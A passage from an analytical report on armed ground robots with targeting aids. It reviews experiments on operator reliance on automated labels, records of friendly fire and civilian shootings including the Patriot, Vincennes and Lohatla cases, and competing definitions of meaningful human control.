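Cadets who saw blurred footage did best when the labels were wrong, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present the figures for each label as results for the cabin clips alone. These figures must cover all the clips, because they average out to the overall totals and because cadets with clear footage got only 61.1 per cent of the cabin clips right.

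Nearly half of the blurred group were in their second year, while everyone in the clear group was in their third or fourth, so the drop in accuracy from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent may not be entirely due to the blurring.

### Could 81 cadets have shown an effect?

The study was too small to detect a modest effect. Each label's percentage in the table is based on about 216 decisions for clear footage and 108 for blurred. A gap between two labels therefore has to reach about 8 percentage points for clear footage, or 12 for blurred, to be statistically significant.

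In the clear clips, cadets made the right decision 2.7 percentage points more often with correct labels than with wrong ones. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 5 points in favour of wrong labels to nearly 11 points in favour of correct ones. Even a 5-point gap would mean 50 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that size, the study would have needed about 1,100 decisions for each kind of label, or roughly 270 cadets. These estimates treat the decisions as independent, although each cadet made 12 of them.

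The sample was large enough to detect the much bigger effects found in other studies. In Holbrook's laboratory, the robot's disagreement cut accuracy by 18 points. If wrong labels had done the same here, the drop would almost certainly have shown up in the clear clips and probably in the blurred ones. The study is therefore good evidence that these cadets did not defer heavily to the labels, but weak evidence that the labels had no influence.

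The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. Half of the labels were wrong, so they were no more useful than a coin toss. Dobos and colleagues add that the briefing warned cadets about possible errors, and that many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The cadets might have paid more attention to labels that were right 95 per cent of the time.

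Many cadets nevertheless thought the labels had affected them. When the footage was blurred, 45 per cent of responses about wrong labels described a negative effect and 22 per cent a positive one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that cadets rated a label positively when it matched what they already believed. Asking operators whether an aid helped them is therefore a poor substitute for checking their decisions.

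### How the unarmed people fared

The most worrying result, which has little to do with the labels, is how often cadets would have shot people in uniform who were carrying a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that, with clear footage, cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held their fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. They take this to mean that cadets hesitated to shoot. But their own statistical model gives only a 32 per cent chance of correctly holding fire when someone in uniform came out of the cabin with a camera and a wrong label, so cadets would have shot about two-thirds of such people.

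These figures are consistent only if 96.1 per cent is the share of cadets' decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9 per cent is the share of their shots that were right. The researchers instead read the two figures as accuracy in each type of situation. About half the clips showed an unarmed person, so that reading would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5 per cent, not 77.6. The following counts, reconstructed from the published percentages, match all of them.

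| | Clear: armed | Clear: unarmed | Blurred: armed | Blurred: unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadet fired | 304 | 137 | 145 | 86 |
| Cadet held fire | 8 | 199 | 13 | 80 |

Cadets shot about 40 per cent of the unarmed people in the clear clips and about half in the blurred ones, but spared very few armed people. They tended to shoot too readily rather than hesitate. Their decisions to hold fire were nearly always right because they seldom held fire unless the person was plainly harmless.

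Most of the unarmed people whom participants shot were holding the camera. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and software will both meet unfamiliar objects in war. Blurring lowered the model's estimate of the probability of a correct decision from 32 to 20 per cent. Correct labels cannot have saved many of these people, since most mistakes in the cabin clips involved the camera and the model showed no significant benefit from correct labels there. Participants who rejected a correct label were not necessarily showing algorithm aversion, because the labels were wrong half the time and deserved little trust. But a reliable aid that participants trusted might have saved the people with cameras in particular.

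These gunners were supposedly safe in a shelter, which on Arkin's argument should have made them patient. But their colleagues were in the open, and the model in the previous section predicts that a safe operator will fire early when comrades are at risk. The cadets' behaviour fits that prediction, though nobody was in real danger and a wrong shot in a simulation has few consequences. They were also highly confident even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

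### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | What people could check | Time to decide | When the advice came | Share of advice that was right | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random robot | Their memory of a symbol | No limit | After a first answer | About half | Large |
| West Point aircraft | A picture and a guide | 7 or 10 seconds | After a first answer | About half | Small for cadets, larger for civilians |
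| Virtual drone | A dim, moving view | 2.5 seconds | At once or about a second later | 78% or 90% | Large |
| Australian remote gun | A film of the person | About 20 seconds | During the film | Half | None detected |

A simple rule accounts for much of this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the operator has a chance c of being right, the aid has a chance r, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is r(1 − c) / (r(1 − c) + c(1 − r)), which is more than half whenever r is greater than c. People who want the right answer should therefore switch to the aid's answer if they think the aid is more accurate than they are.

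Holbrook's online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were wrong about the robot, but switching to its answer made sense given that belief. The Australian cadets trusted their eyes and distrusted the labels, so they kept their own answers. If this explanation is right, anything that makes people less sure of their own judgement makes them defer more.

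**Image quality** should therefore matter a lot. The two groups of cadets could examine a picture, while Holbrook's participants had nothing to look at. The Australian experiment tested this directly by blurring the film. Cadets who saw the blurred film said the labels affected them more, but their decisions showed no such effect. This is not strong evidence against the idea, because the blurred group had only 27 cadets.

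**Time pressure** is also a plausible cause. The Australian cadets had eight times as long as Baker's participants to study each target, and some complained that the clips were too slow. But Baker's participants also had a worse view and a more reliable aid, and none of these experiments changed only the time limit.

**Whether people judge before seeing the advice** does not fully explain how often they follow it. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets both answered first, but only Holbrook's participants switched to the machine's answer in most disagreements. The Australian cadets saw the labels while they were still deciding, and the labels had no detectable effect. Answering first probably helps mainly when people have good evidence for their answer.

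**Training** may explain the results, but this is unproven. Both groups of cadets resisted wrong advice, while students and members of the public often followed it. But the cadets also had good evidence to check. Giving cadets Holbrook's memory task would help to show whether training protects people when they cannot check the machine.

By the same rule, an operator with a better aid may catch none of its mistakes. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time and the operator, looking at a distant figure, is right 70 per cent of the time, the aid will be right in 89 per cent of their disagreements. An operator who cares only about being right most often will therefore follow it every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Experiments with labels that are wrong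 half the time may therefore make operators look more sceptical than they would be with a good aid.

### Which experiments resemble a robot gunner's job?

The Australian experiment is closest to a real gunner's job in the role it gave participants, its moving picture and its rules for opening fire. But its cadets judged only one person at a time, had no robot to drive and saw a label that was useless on average. A real gunner would also face long periods in which nothing happens and the aid is nearly always right.

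Baker's experiment, with its moving camera, bad light and 2.5-second deadline, is closer to a fast engagement. But participants only had to tell two kinds of object apart, which is simpler than judging a person's intentions. The West Point task resembles the work of an air-defence crew, since aircraft have fixed shapes that people can compare with a guide. Dzindolet's slides test detection reasonably well. Holbrook's memory task has little in common with watching a live picture.

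Omission errors have received too little attention in these experiments. The best evidence comes from the cueing studies by Chen and colleagues, whose participants also managed a robot.

Researchers have struggled to test reliance in more realistic conditions. Bryant writes that the Canadian research programme cancelled its planned final field test because exercise organisers were unwilling to change their plans enough for a proper comparison. A large exercise in Florida in 2008 looked promising, but the researchers had no way to measure the relevant human performance directly.

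### Remedies

Some evidence supports telling operators how reliable the aid is. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people identify simulated soldiers with an aid that recognised friendly transponders and marked everyone else as unknown. The half who were told how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when its reliability changed. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson studied how to display this information. Bryant, summarising the same research programme, reports that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity instead of showing them separately, and that they told targets apart better when a graphic visibly degraded as reliability fell.

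The West Point cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still being tested. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

An army can supply such a figure only if it knows how reliable the aid is where the robot is operating. Showing operators in a village a figure measured on a firing range would encourage misplaced trust. A general warning that the aid can make mistakes is no substitute. Holbrook's participants still deferred to the robot after hearing one, and the Australian cadets may have ignored the labels partly because they had been warned.

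Showing operators the evidence seems better than only pointing at a target. In Warden and colleagues' headset experiment, a picture helped students catch more wrong cues than an arrow did, but it slowed their search.

Asking operators to judge before they see a label is harder to recommend on current evidence. But it would record their initial judgments, so an army could later see how often the software had led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Delaying the label would be a simpler version, but nobody has tested delay with two equally reliable aids.

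A second operator is a weaker safeguard than it seems if both operators see the same label. Baker and colleagues combined their participants' answers into simulated teams. Teams of eight were right only 74 per cent of the time when an instant cue was wrong, because the cue had led many members into the same mistake, but they were always right when a delayed cue was wrong. However, only about 15 delayed cues were wrong, and the team members never spoke to each other. These results suggest hiding the label from one operator until that person has made a judgement.

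Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend training soldiers with aids that sometimes fail. This is sensible, but none of these experiments compared soldiers before and after such training. And if the practice aid fails much more often than the real one, soldiers may learn to ignore correct warnings, as the cadets with the camera clips seem to have done.

With a gun, armies could also treat every disagreement between the operator and the aid as a reason not to fire. The rule about following the more accurate adviser counts all mistakes equally, but a person who is 89 per cent likely to be an enemy has an 11 per cent chance of being someone else. In the catch-rate example, firing only when both independently judge someone to be an enemy limits wrongful shootings to 5 civilians in every 1,000. If the aid recognises 95 per cent of enemies and the operator 90 per cent, the crew would still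 fire at about 86 per cent of them. The other 14 per cent could endanger friendly troops, so a crew under attack may be unwilling to let that many go. It may also lack the time for the operator to judge each person separately, which took about 12 seconds in the experiment by Kaza and colleagues.

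## Error in combat: what the record shows

In the experiments on reliance, a wrong decision harmed nobody. Evidence about wrongful shootings in combat comes from military inquiries, casualty counts and leaked reports. Most of it concerns soldiers who had no targeting aid, so it mainly shows the level of error that an aid would have to improve on. The best-documented failures of automated weapons come from air defence, and only some of their lessons apply to ground robots.

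### Five kinds of error

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | The crew fires at a civilian or someone else the law protects, believing the person to be a lawful target | Soldiers shoot a driver who did not see their signals to stop |
| Own side | The crew fires at friendly troops, believing them to be enemies | One tank fires on another from the same army |
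| Excessive harm | The target is lawful, but the attack can be expected to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage | A crew fires an explosive shell at one soldier in a full market |
| Malfunction | The weapon does something its crew did not command | A gun swings round while firing |
| Failure to fire | The crew spares an attacker, who then harms someone | A guard lets a car bomb through |

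The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, part of a U.S. Army newsletter about the 1991 Gulf War and earlier fighting, defines fratricide as using weapons "with the intent to kill the enemy" and unintentionally killing or injuring one's own side. This definition excludes cases where a gun malfunctions during target practice and kills soldiers on its own side. Such faults rarely cause friendly-fire deaths. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report for the U.S. Congress, found that almost all the incidents it reviewed resulted from deliberate but mistaken human decisions.

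Crews who must have stronger proof before firing shoot fewer friends but spare more attackers, the same trade-off as in setting an aid's detection threshold. Beyond some point, a stricter rule causes more losses to enemy fire than it prevents from friendly fire. Critics alleged that this happened in the Gulf War, saying that strict identification rules let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Department of Defense was uncertain but believed that a missile fired from the ground had hit the jet.

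### Rates and totals

Even when only a small share of engagements go wrong, the total number of errors can be high if there are many engagements. At the U.S. Army's National Training Center, where lasers record hits in mock battles, friendly fire made up about three times as large a share of hits in attack as in defence. But defenders scored more hits overall, so they hit nearly as many of their own side as attackers did. The Center for Army Lessons Learned illustrates this with round numbers, in which 15 per cent of 100 hits and 5 per cent of 300 hits both come to 15 friendly hits.

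The rate also depends on what the errors are compared with. In the Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72, which was 17 per cent of the 615 American casualties. The center prefers to compare those 107 people with everyone American forces hit, including at least 20,000 enemy casualties. That gives a rate of about half a per cent, which is closer to an error rate for American shooting.

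Friendly fire's share of casualties can also rise without any change in how well crews shoot. The 35 Americans killed by friendly fire were 24 per cent of the 148 combat deaths because the enemy killed only 113. If the enemy had killed 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3 per cent.

### One fault in every machine

Machines with the same software can all make the same mistake, while errors by separate gunners tend to be scattered. If gunners take part in 1,000 engagements, with an independent 2 per cent chance of error in each, they will nearly always make between 11 and 29 errors in total.

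Now suppose a fleet of robots carries software that makes no errors in nine operations out of ten. In the tenth, it gets 20 per cent of targets wrong because local farmers carry a tool that it mistakes for a rifle. If each operation has 1,000 engagements and the operators accept every label, the average is again 20 errors per operation, but all 200 errors occur in the tenth operation. A test that did not include such farmers would reveal no errors.

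A single software update can correct a shared fault in every robot, but only if someone notices the fault, reports it and writes the fix.

### Friendly fire without targeting aids

Military writers long put friendly fire at about 2 per cent of casualties, a figure dating from the Second World War. In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the military historian Christopher Lawrence thinks this was probably too low and knows of no definitive study since then. In the same discussion, the historian Dermot Rooney cites a Canadian study of one Allied offensive in which friendly artillery caused 7 to 21 per cent of casualties. Steinweg, in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, concluded from small medical studies that friendly fire usually caused 10 to 15 per cent of casualties.

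Figures for more recent wars are also well above 2 per cent. The 2003 counts in the table come from Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts, and exclude deaths from accidents and illness. The counts for Gaza include accidents.

| War | Deaths counted | From friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 148 Americans | 35 (24%) |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 109 Americans | 19 (17%) |
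| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 14 Britons | 6 (43%) |
| Gaza, early in the ground operation | 105 Israelis | 13 (12%) |
| Gaza, by 2025 | 451 Israelis | 31 (7%) |

The Israeli figures come from the army, as reported in Naharnet's *Israel army says over 10% of soldier deaths in Gaza from friendly fire*, and from the broadcaster Kan, as reported by Israel National News. A few incidents can change such percentages greatly. Gadsden and Outteridge describe three incidents that killed five Britons, probably five of the six British deaths.

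Friendly fire is best counted for the Gulf War, partly because only U.S. tanks fired depleted uranium shells. These left detectable traces on whatever they hit, so investigators could tell when an American tank had hit a friendly vehicle. In earlier wars, the shooter and the victims might never have known that the fire was friendly. Better detection therefore probably explains some of the apparent increase in friendly fire since the Second World War.

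These figures are shares of casualties, not error rates per engagement. The closest thing to an error rate for unaided ground gunners comes from the National Training Center's records of mock battles from 1986 to 1990. Under some conditions, as many as 10.9 per cent of attempted direct-fire engagements were against friendly forces. The figure is a rough guide, because the computers recorded only a fraction of engagements and nobody faced real danger.

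Of the 15 U.S. Army friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf War, 12 involved ground vehicles firing directly at other vehicles, and 11 of those happened at night. Dust, smoke, rain or fog obscured the view in nearly all of them. American guns could hit vehicles at much greater distances than their gunners could identify them, so the gunners relied heavily on knowing where friendly units were supposed to be.

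On 25 March 2003, near Basra, the commander of a British Challenger 2 tank saw "hotspots" that he took for enemy soldiers. He got permission and fired a high-explosive round, which landed near two other British tanks and injured several crewmen. A few minutes later, his crew mistook one of those tanks, which was reversing, for an enemy vehicle. Their second round hit the other tank and killed two soldiers.

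The inquiry found that commanders had not properly briefed the crew on unit boundaries, and that the crew had not completed the identification procedure correctly. The tank's map orientation, gun position indicator and laser rangefinder were also inaccurate. Accurate plotting would have shown that the target was on the friendly side of a canal. Software might have correctly labelled the shapes as people and vehicles and still not prevented the deaths.

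A 1986 Rand Corporation study of 83 practice battles, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned summarises, found that half of the vehicles that fired on friends could have avoided it if their crews had known where their sister units were. Another 33 per cent would have needed the positions of isolated friendly vehicles, and only 16 per cent would have needed a device to tell friend from foe in a mixed group. An accurate map of friendly positions might therefore prevent more fratricide than a better classifier. But these shares do not strictly measure what each remedy would prevent. In a computer simulation described in *Avoiding Fratricide*, either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect identification eliminated fratricide, because breaking the chain of errors at any point is enough to prevent it.

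### Civilians at checkpoints and on patrol

Armies have counted their own dead more carefully than the civilians they shot. Human Rights Watch (2003) described American soldiers in Iraq killing civilians at checkpoints, in raids and after roadside attacks. The U.S. military kept no statistics on the civilian deaths it caused. The best later figures cover checkpoints and convoys.

Soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq were supposed to escalate in steps, from signals and warning shots to firing at the vehicle and finally the driver. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) counted 13,963 incidents in leaked American reports from 2004 to 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but the reports record 832 deaths. Of the dead, 681 were civilians, 120 (about one in seven) were insurgents, and the rest were Iraqi soldiers and police.

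In 2008, soldiers killed an elderly pickup driver who had cataracts and apparently did not see them waving at him. He tried to stop when they fired warning shots, but his brakes were poor. In Ramadi in 2005, marines first aimed at the front of a car that had not slowed down. The shots are believed to have passed through the car at floor level, where the family had put their children, and the shooting killed seven people.

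*Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports that troops at checkpoints and in convoys in Afghanistan killed 30 people and wounded 80 over several months, and that none of those shot proved to be a danger. Their commander, General Stanley McChrystal, told his troops, "We've shot an amazing number of people" (Talking Points Memo, *Gen. McChrystal*). These figures may leave out real attackers if the military recorded their cases as attacks.

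The soldiers had reason to be afraid. Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) reports that a gunner near Fallujah correctly fired at a vehicle full of explosives. But nearly all drivers were harmless, so even if soldiers rarely mistook one for a bomber, those mistakes could cause more deaths than correct shots at bombers. This base-rate problem affects human guards as much as software.

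American commanders reduced these deaths without targeting software. Over eight weeks in early 2006 there were more than 600 incidents, about 75 a week, and about 5 per cent of them killed a civilian. Macdonald (2006) reported that, after orders to improve checkpoint procedures, deaths had fallen to one a week by June, from four a week in January and seven a week in 2005. One week in June had about 50 incidents. If that week was typical, the number of incidents had fallen by a third and the share that killed a civilian had fallen from 5 to 2 per cent, which together would reduce deaths by nearly three-quarters.

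### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence units, whose systems ran largely automatically, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

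Gadsden and Outteridge summarise the British inquiry into the Tornado case. The aircraft was returning to base on 22 March when its flight path matched the Patriot system's overly general criteria for a missile. Its transponder had a fault unknown to the aircrew and did not send the coded reply that would have prevented this classification. The Patriot crew thought the missile was coming at them and had about a minute to respond. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay and had poor information about the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

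The error rate again depends on what the shootdowns are compared with. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets, of which nine were real missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were fratricides. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, so the units shot down roughly one flight in every 20,000. Because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, firing wrongly on one flight in 4,500 would have made half of all engagements mistakes. Several batteries could also observe the same flight, which gave the system more chances to make an error.

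The misclassification was a shared fault that the Army already had reason to know about. Hawley reports that operational tests had revealed it, but that upgrades did not fully correct it and operator training did not cover it. A reporter who had travelled with Patriot batteries told CBS News that screens showed missiles that did not exist or labelled American aircraft as missiles. CBS News also cited an Army report of trouble at various Patriot sites.

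The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. Hawley agreed but thought this would need better training and more experienced crews. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and made a related criticism, that automation left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role.

For ground robots, the case shows that a person will not correct a wrong label if they have neither the information nor the training to question it. It also shows that finding a fault in testing helps only if someone fixes it or warns the operators. But the Patriot crew saw a radar track, while a robot's gunner usually has a picture of the target. The crew also believed their own lives were in danger, which a distant operator has no reason to think. The 18 per cent rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an armed robot's operator would fire on friendly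 forces.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar and computer displays, had tracked the aircraft correctly.

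The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes reviews by two senior officers, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. Their accounts allow a reconstruction of the main steps:

1. The airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats.
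2. An operator sent an identification query and received a code associated with F-14s. The reply may have come from a military aircraft at the airfield, because the equipment kept querying the same area until someone adjusted it by hand.
3. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the label.
4. A crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing.
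5. An officer passed this on to the captain without checking the display in front of him.
6. The captain fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away and above 13,000 feet. Crist put his final decision window at less than a minute.

Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of a story misperceives evidence that contradicts it. The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. At least one other American ship had the same information and interpreted it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

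Kahn and colleagues' description of this as algorithm aversion fits poorly, because the crew did not consider a recommendation from Aegis and reject it. Crowe noted that the system could not identify aircraft types and that people had to make that judgement. The crew relied on a misattributed identification signal, then failed to read accurate data that might have made them doubt it.

A robot's operator could make the same mistake by continuing to see an enemy because of an earlier label. Crowe recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to infer this from changing numbers. A robot's display could similarly draw attention to a change, such as a tracked man dropping his weapon. But the *Vincennes* crew had to combine reports from many people during a battle at sea. A robot gunner who sees the target directly has fewer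 chances to receive a false report, but also fewer colleagues who might notice a mistake.

### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training centre. Early reports blamed a computerised gun that had gone "haywire" (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). The official findings do not support the idea that software selected anyone as a target.

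Defence minister Lekota (2007) told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. Technicians repaired a stoppage in one gun, but when its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the line in under a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight rounds in two seconds, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

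The gun was in manual mode, in which the crew aims and then clamps the barrels. In electric mode, a computer is supposed to keep the barrels within a safe arc. A board of inquiry concluded that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

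The board and the police ruled out negligence. But Richard Young, a defence technology specialist, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because information available at the time suggested that nobody had fitted physical stops to limit the gun's swing. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition politician was still asking for answers later, so the public cannot easily check the board's reasoning.

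Of the three cases, this one involves the weapon most like an armed robot's, since remote weapon stations also use powered mounts to turn loaded guns. The Wingman robot's gun also sometimes moved or fired when its gunner did not want it to. Requiring a person's consent to fire does not protect against such faults. The Lohatla crew had intended to fire, but not in that direction. Physical stops would protect people better, as would keeping them out of the gun's possible arc. The accident provides no evidence about whether software can identify people correctly.

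### Do aids reduce error? Four premises

The argument that targeting aids make wrongful shootings rarer needs four premises:

- The aid is more accurate than the gunner.
- The gunner uses it well.
- The time it saves goes to checking targets.
- The number of engagements stays the same.

Accuracy depends on the task. Aegis measured altitude more accurately than its crew reported it. Patriot did well against incoming missiles, with eight of nine interceptions judged successful and the ninth probably successful, but it misclassified friendly aircraft. None of the trials described earlier made such a comparison for ground gunners in a real combat area.

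An aid may also give accurate information that does not help a soldier decide whether to fire. At the Iraqi checkpoints, soldiers could usually see the car but did not know why it had not stopped. Labelling it "car" or even "approaching fast" would have added nothing to what they knew. An aid that counted the people inside might have been more useful, if its camera could see them. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli wanted gunners to count the occupants because few, if any, suicide car bombers had carried passengers.

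An army cannot assume **good use** of the aid. The Patriot crews accepted wrong labels, and the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. Laboratory results range from heavy deference to no detectable effect of wrong labels. Even a misused aid can reduce errors overall if it is right often enough, so the argument can still hold if this premise is partly false.

Extra time for checking helps only if somebody looks at the right evidence. The captain of the *Vincennes* had permission to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away, and one of his officers asked him to. He waited because the aircraft was not giving off the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. But the gunboats occupied most of his attention for the remaining minutes, and false reports that the aircraft was descending arrived while he waited. Developers of ground targeting aids have mostly promised faster engagements rather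 than more time for checking.

**The number of engagements** may change because an aid makes shooting easier. In the invented example below, an aid halves the error rate.

| | Engagements | Error rate | Wrongful shootings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Aid, same number of engagements | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Aid, twice as many | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Aid, three times as many | 300 | 2% | 6 |

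If the error rate halves and the number of engagements triples, wrongful shootings rise by half. Four in 100 engagements, for example, would become six in 300. To keep the total at four across 300 engagements, the aid would have to cut the error rate from 4 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A commander who compares errors with enemies hit would still see an improvement, from 4 errors for 96 enemies to 6 for 294, even though there would be two more wrongful shootings among the people living nearby.

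The extra engagements may also be riskier than the original ones. At the National Training Center, crews fired less often beyond 2,000 metres, but a larger share of those shots were at friendly forces. If an aid leads crews to take more shots at such distances, the error rate may rise above 2 per cent.

It is uncertain whether targeting aids increase the number of engagements. ATLAS is claimed to let a crew engage three targets in the time it takes to engage one, but a crew facing only one enemy would still engage only one. Robots might also replace more dangerous weapons. Artillery and aircraft caused almost three-quarters of friendly-fire incidents in earlier wars of the twentieth century, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. If robots' guns replaced some of that fire, total errors could fall even as robot engagements rose. A fair comparison would therefore have to include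 all the weapons an army uses.

### The missing count for armed robots

The public accounts of armed ground robots give no count of how often the robots have wrongly shot civilians or friendly troops. OECD's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Combat Robot Engages and Injures Russian Soldier*, another AI-generated database entry, calls one shooting a rare documented case of an AI-powered weapon directly harming a person in Ukraine. The target was an enemy soldier, and nothing in the entry suggests the shooting was a mistake.

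Even if 100 of the robot attacks by Makar's company had all gone without error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 100 attacks.

To find out whether aids help, an army would need to record:

- every engagement, including the target, the distance, the weapon and who was nearby
- whether the aid was on, what label it gave and when the operator saw it
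- cases in which the operator decided not to fire, and what happened afterwards
- malfunctions and near misses, even when nobody was hurt
- similar engagements by crews without the aid, in the same area and period
- an independent finding about who the target was, wherever one is possible.

Existing records of error in combat are incomplete and hard to compare. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), which called itself the first comprehensive examination of civilian casualties in ongoing American operations, relied on data that ranged from "robust" to "nonexistent". No one in the department was responsible for assessing the whole problem. British inquiries into friendly fire each used its own method, so Gadsden and Outteridge's colleagues had to create a common list of 12 types of cause before they could compare ten incidents.

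An army would also need about 1,100 engagements with the aid and 1,100 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4 to 2 per cent. It would have to investigate both groups equally thoroughly, because if the robots recorded video and the unaided crews did not, investigators would find a larger share of the robots' mistakes, much as uranium traces exposed friendly fire by American tanks.

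## Meaningful human control: rival definitions and who answers for a wrong shot

Investigators of a wrongful shooting have to establish who controlled the gun as well as what went wrong. Many diplomats, lawyers and campaigners say that a person should always have "meaningful human control" over a weapon, but they disagree about how much that person must understand, judge and be able to stop. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. The term was a central theme of UN talks by 2014, but it has no agreed definition and is not part of the law of war.

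An invented case helps show where the definitions differ. A robot with a machine gun guards a footbridge, and its operator has orders to hold the crossing. At night its thermal camera picks up a man 300 metres away, and the software draws a box around him labelled "person, armed". In four seconds he will reach a wall from which he could shoot at soldiers near the bridge. The operator approves the shot just before the man reaches the wall.

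With the hypothetical camera described earlier, the operator could probably see at that distance that the man was carrying something, but not whether it was a weapon, so they could not check the word "armed" against the image.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict applies to a wrong shot whichever definition of control an army prefers. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross also regards these rules as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

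Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps that make both judgements possible. The protocol places most of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include people far from the robot.

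| Duty | Planners, hours earlier | Operator, in four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Find out who uses the bridge, and when | Decide whether this man is a lawful target |
| Proportionality | Consider who lives within range of the gun | Notice whether anyone else is in the line of fire |
| Precautions | Choose the weapon and its position, and arrange a drone or a warning | Take any further look that is possible, and stop if the man proves to be protected |

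The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Having only four seconds limits what the operator can do to check the man, but if doubt remains, the operator must treat him as a civilian. The order to hold the crossing does not change this, because an order cannot determine the man's legal status.

Planners have less excuse because they helped create the deadline. They could have placed a second camera nearer the path, fitted a loudspeaker or closed the bridge at night.

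No treaty sets a minimum time for a decision to fire or requires a person to approve each shot. The dispute over meaningful human control is largely about whether such rules should exist.

### Control over each attack

In *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013), Article 36 asked for human control over every individual attack and divided it into three parts. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects of the weapon and why something has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

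Pressing a button is a positive action, so the shot at the bridge meets that part of the standard. It fails the information requirement, because the operator cannot tell from the label what in the picture made the software classify the man as armed. A display that showed the object, the software's past error rate with similar objects and the wider scene would come closer to meeting that requirement.

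Sharkey goes further and wants operators to take an active mental part in the attack and to deliberate about the target, the need to attack it and the likely side effects. He would reject the arrangement at the bridge, which is level 3 on his scale.

His verdict could change if the operator had followed the man by drone for ten minutes and seen him fire at the soldiers. The operator would then have already deliberated about the target and would use the last four seconds only to decide when to shoot. The screen would look the same in both cases, so an inspector could not tell from the design alone whether Sharkey's conditions had been met.

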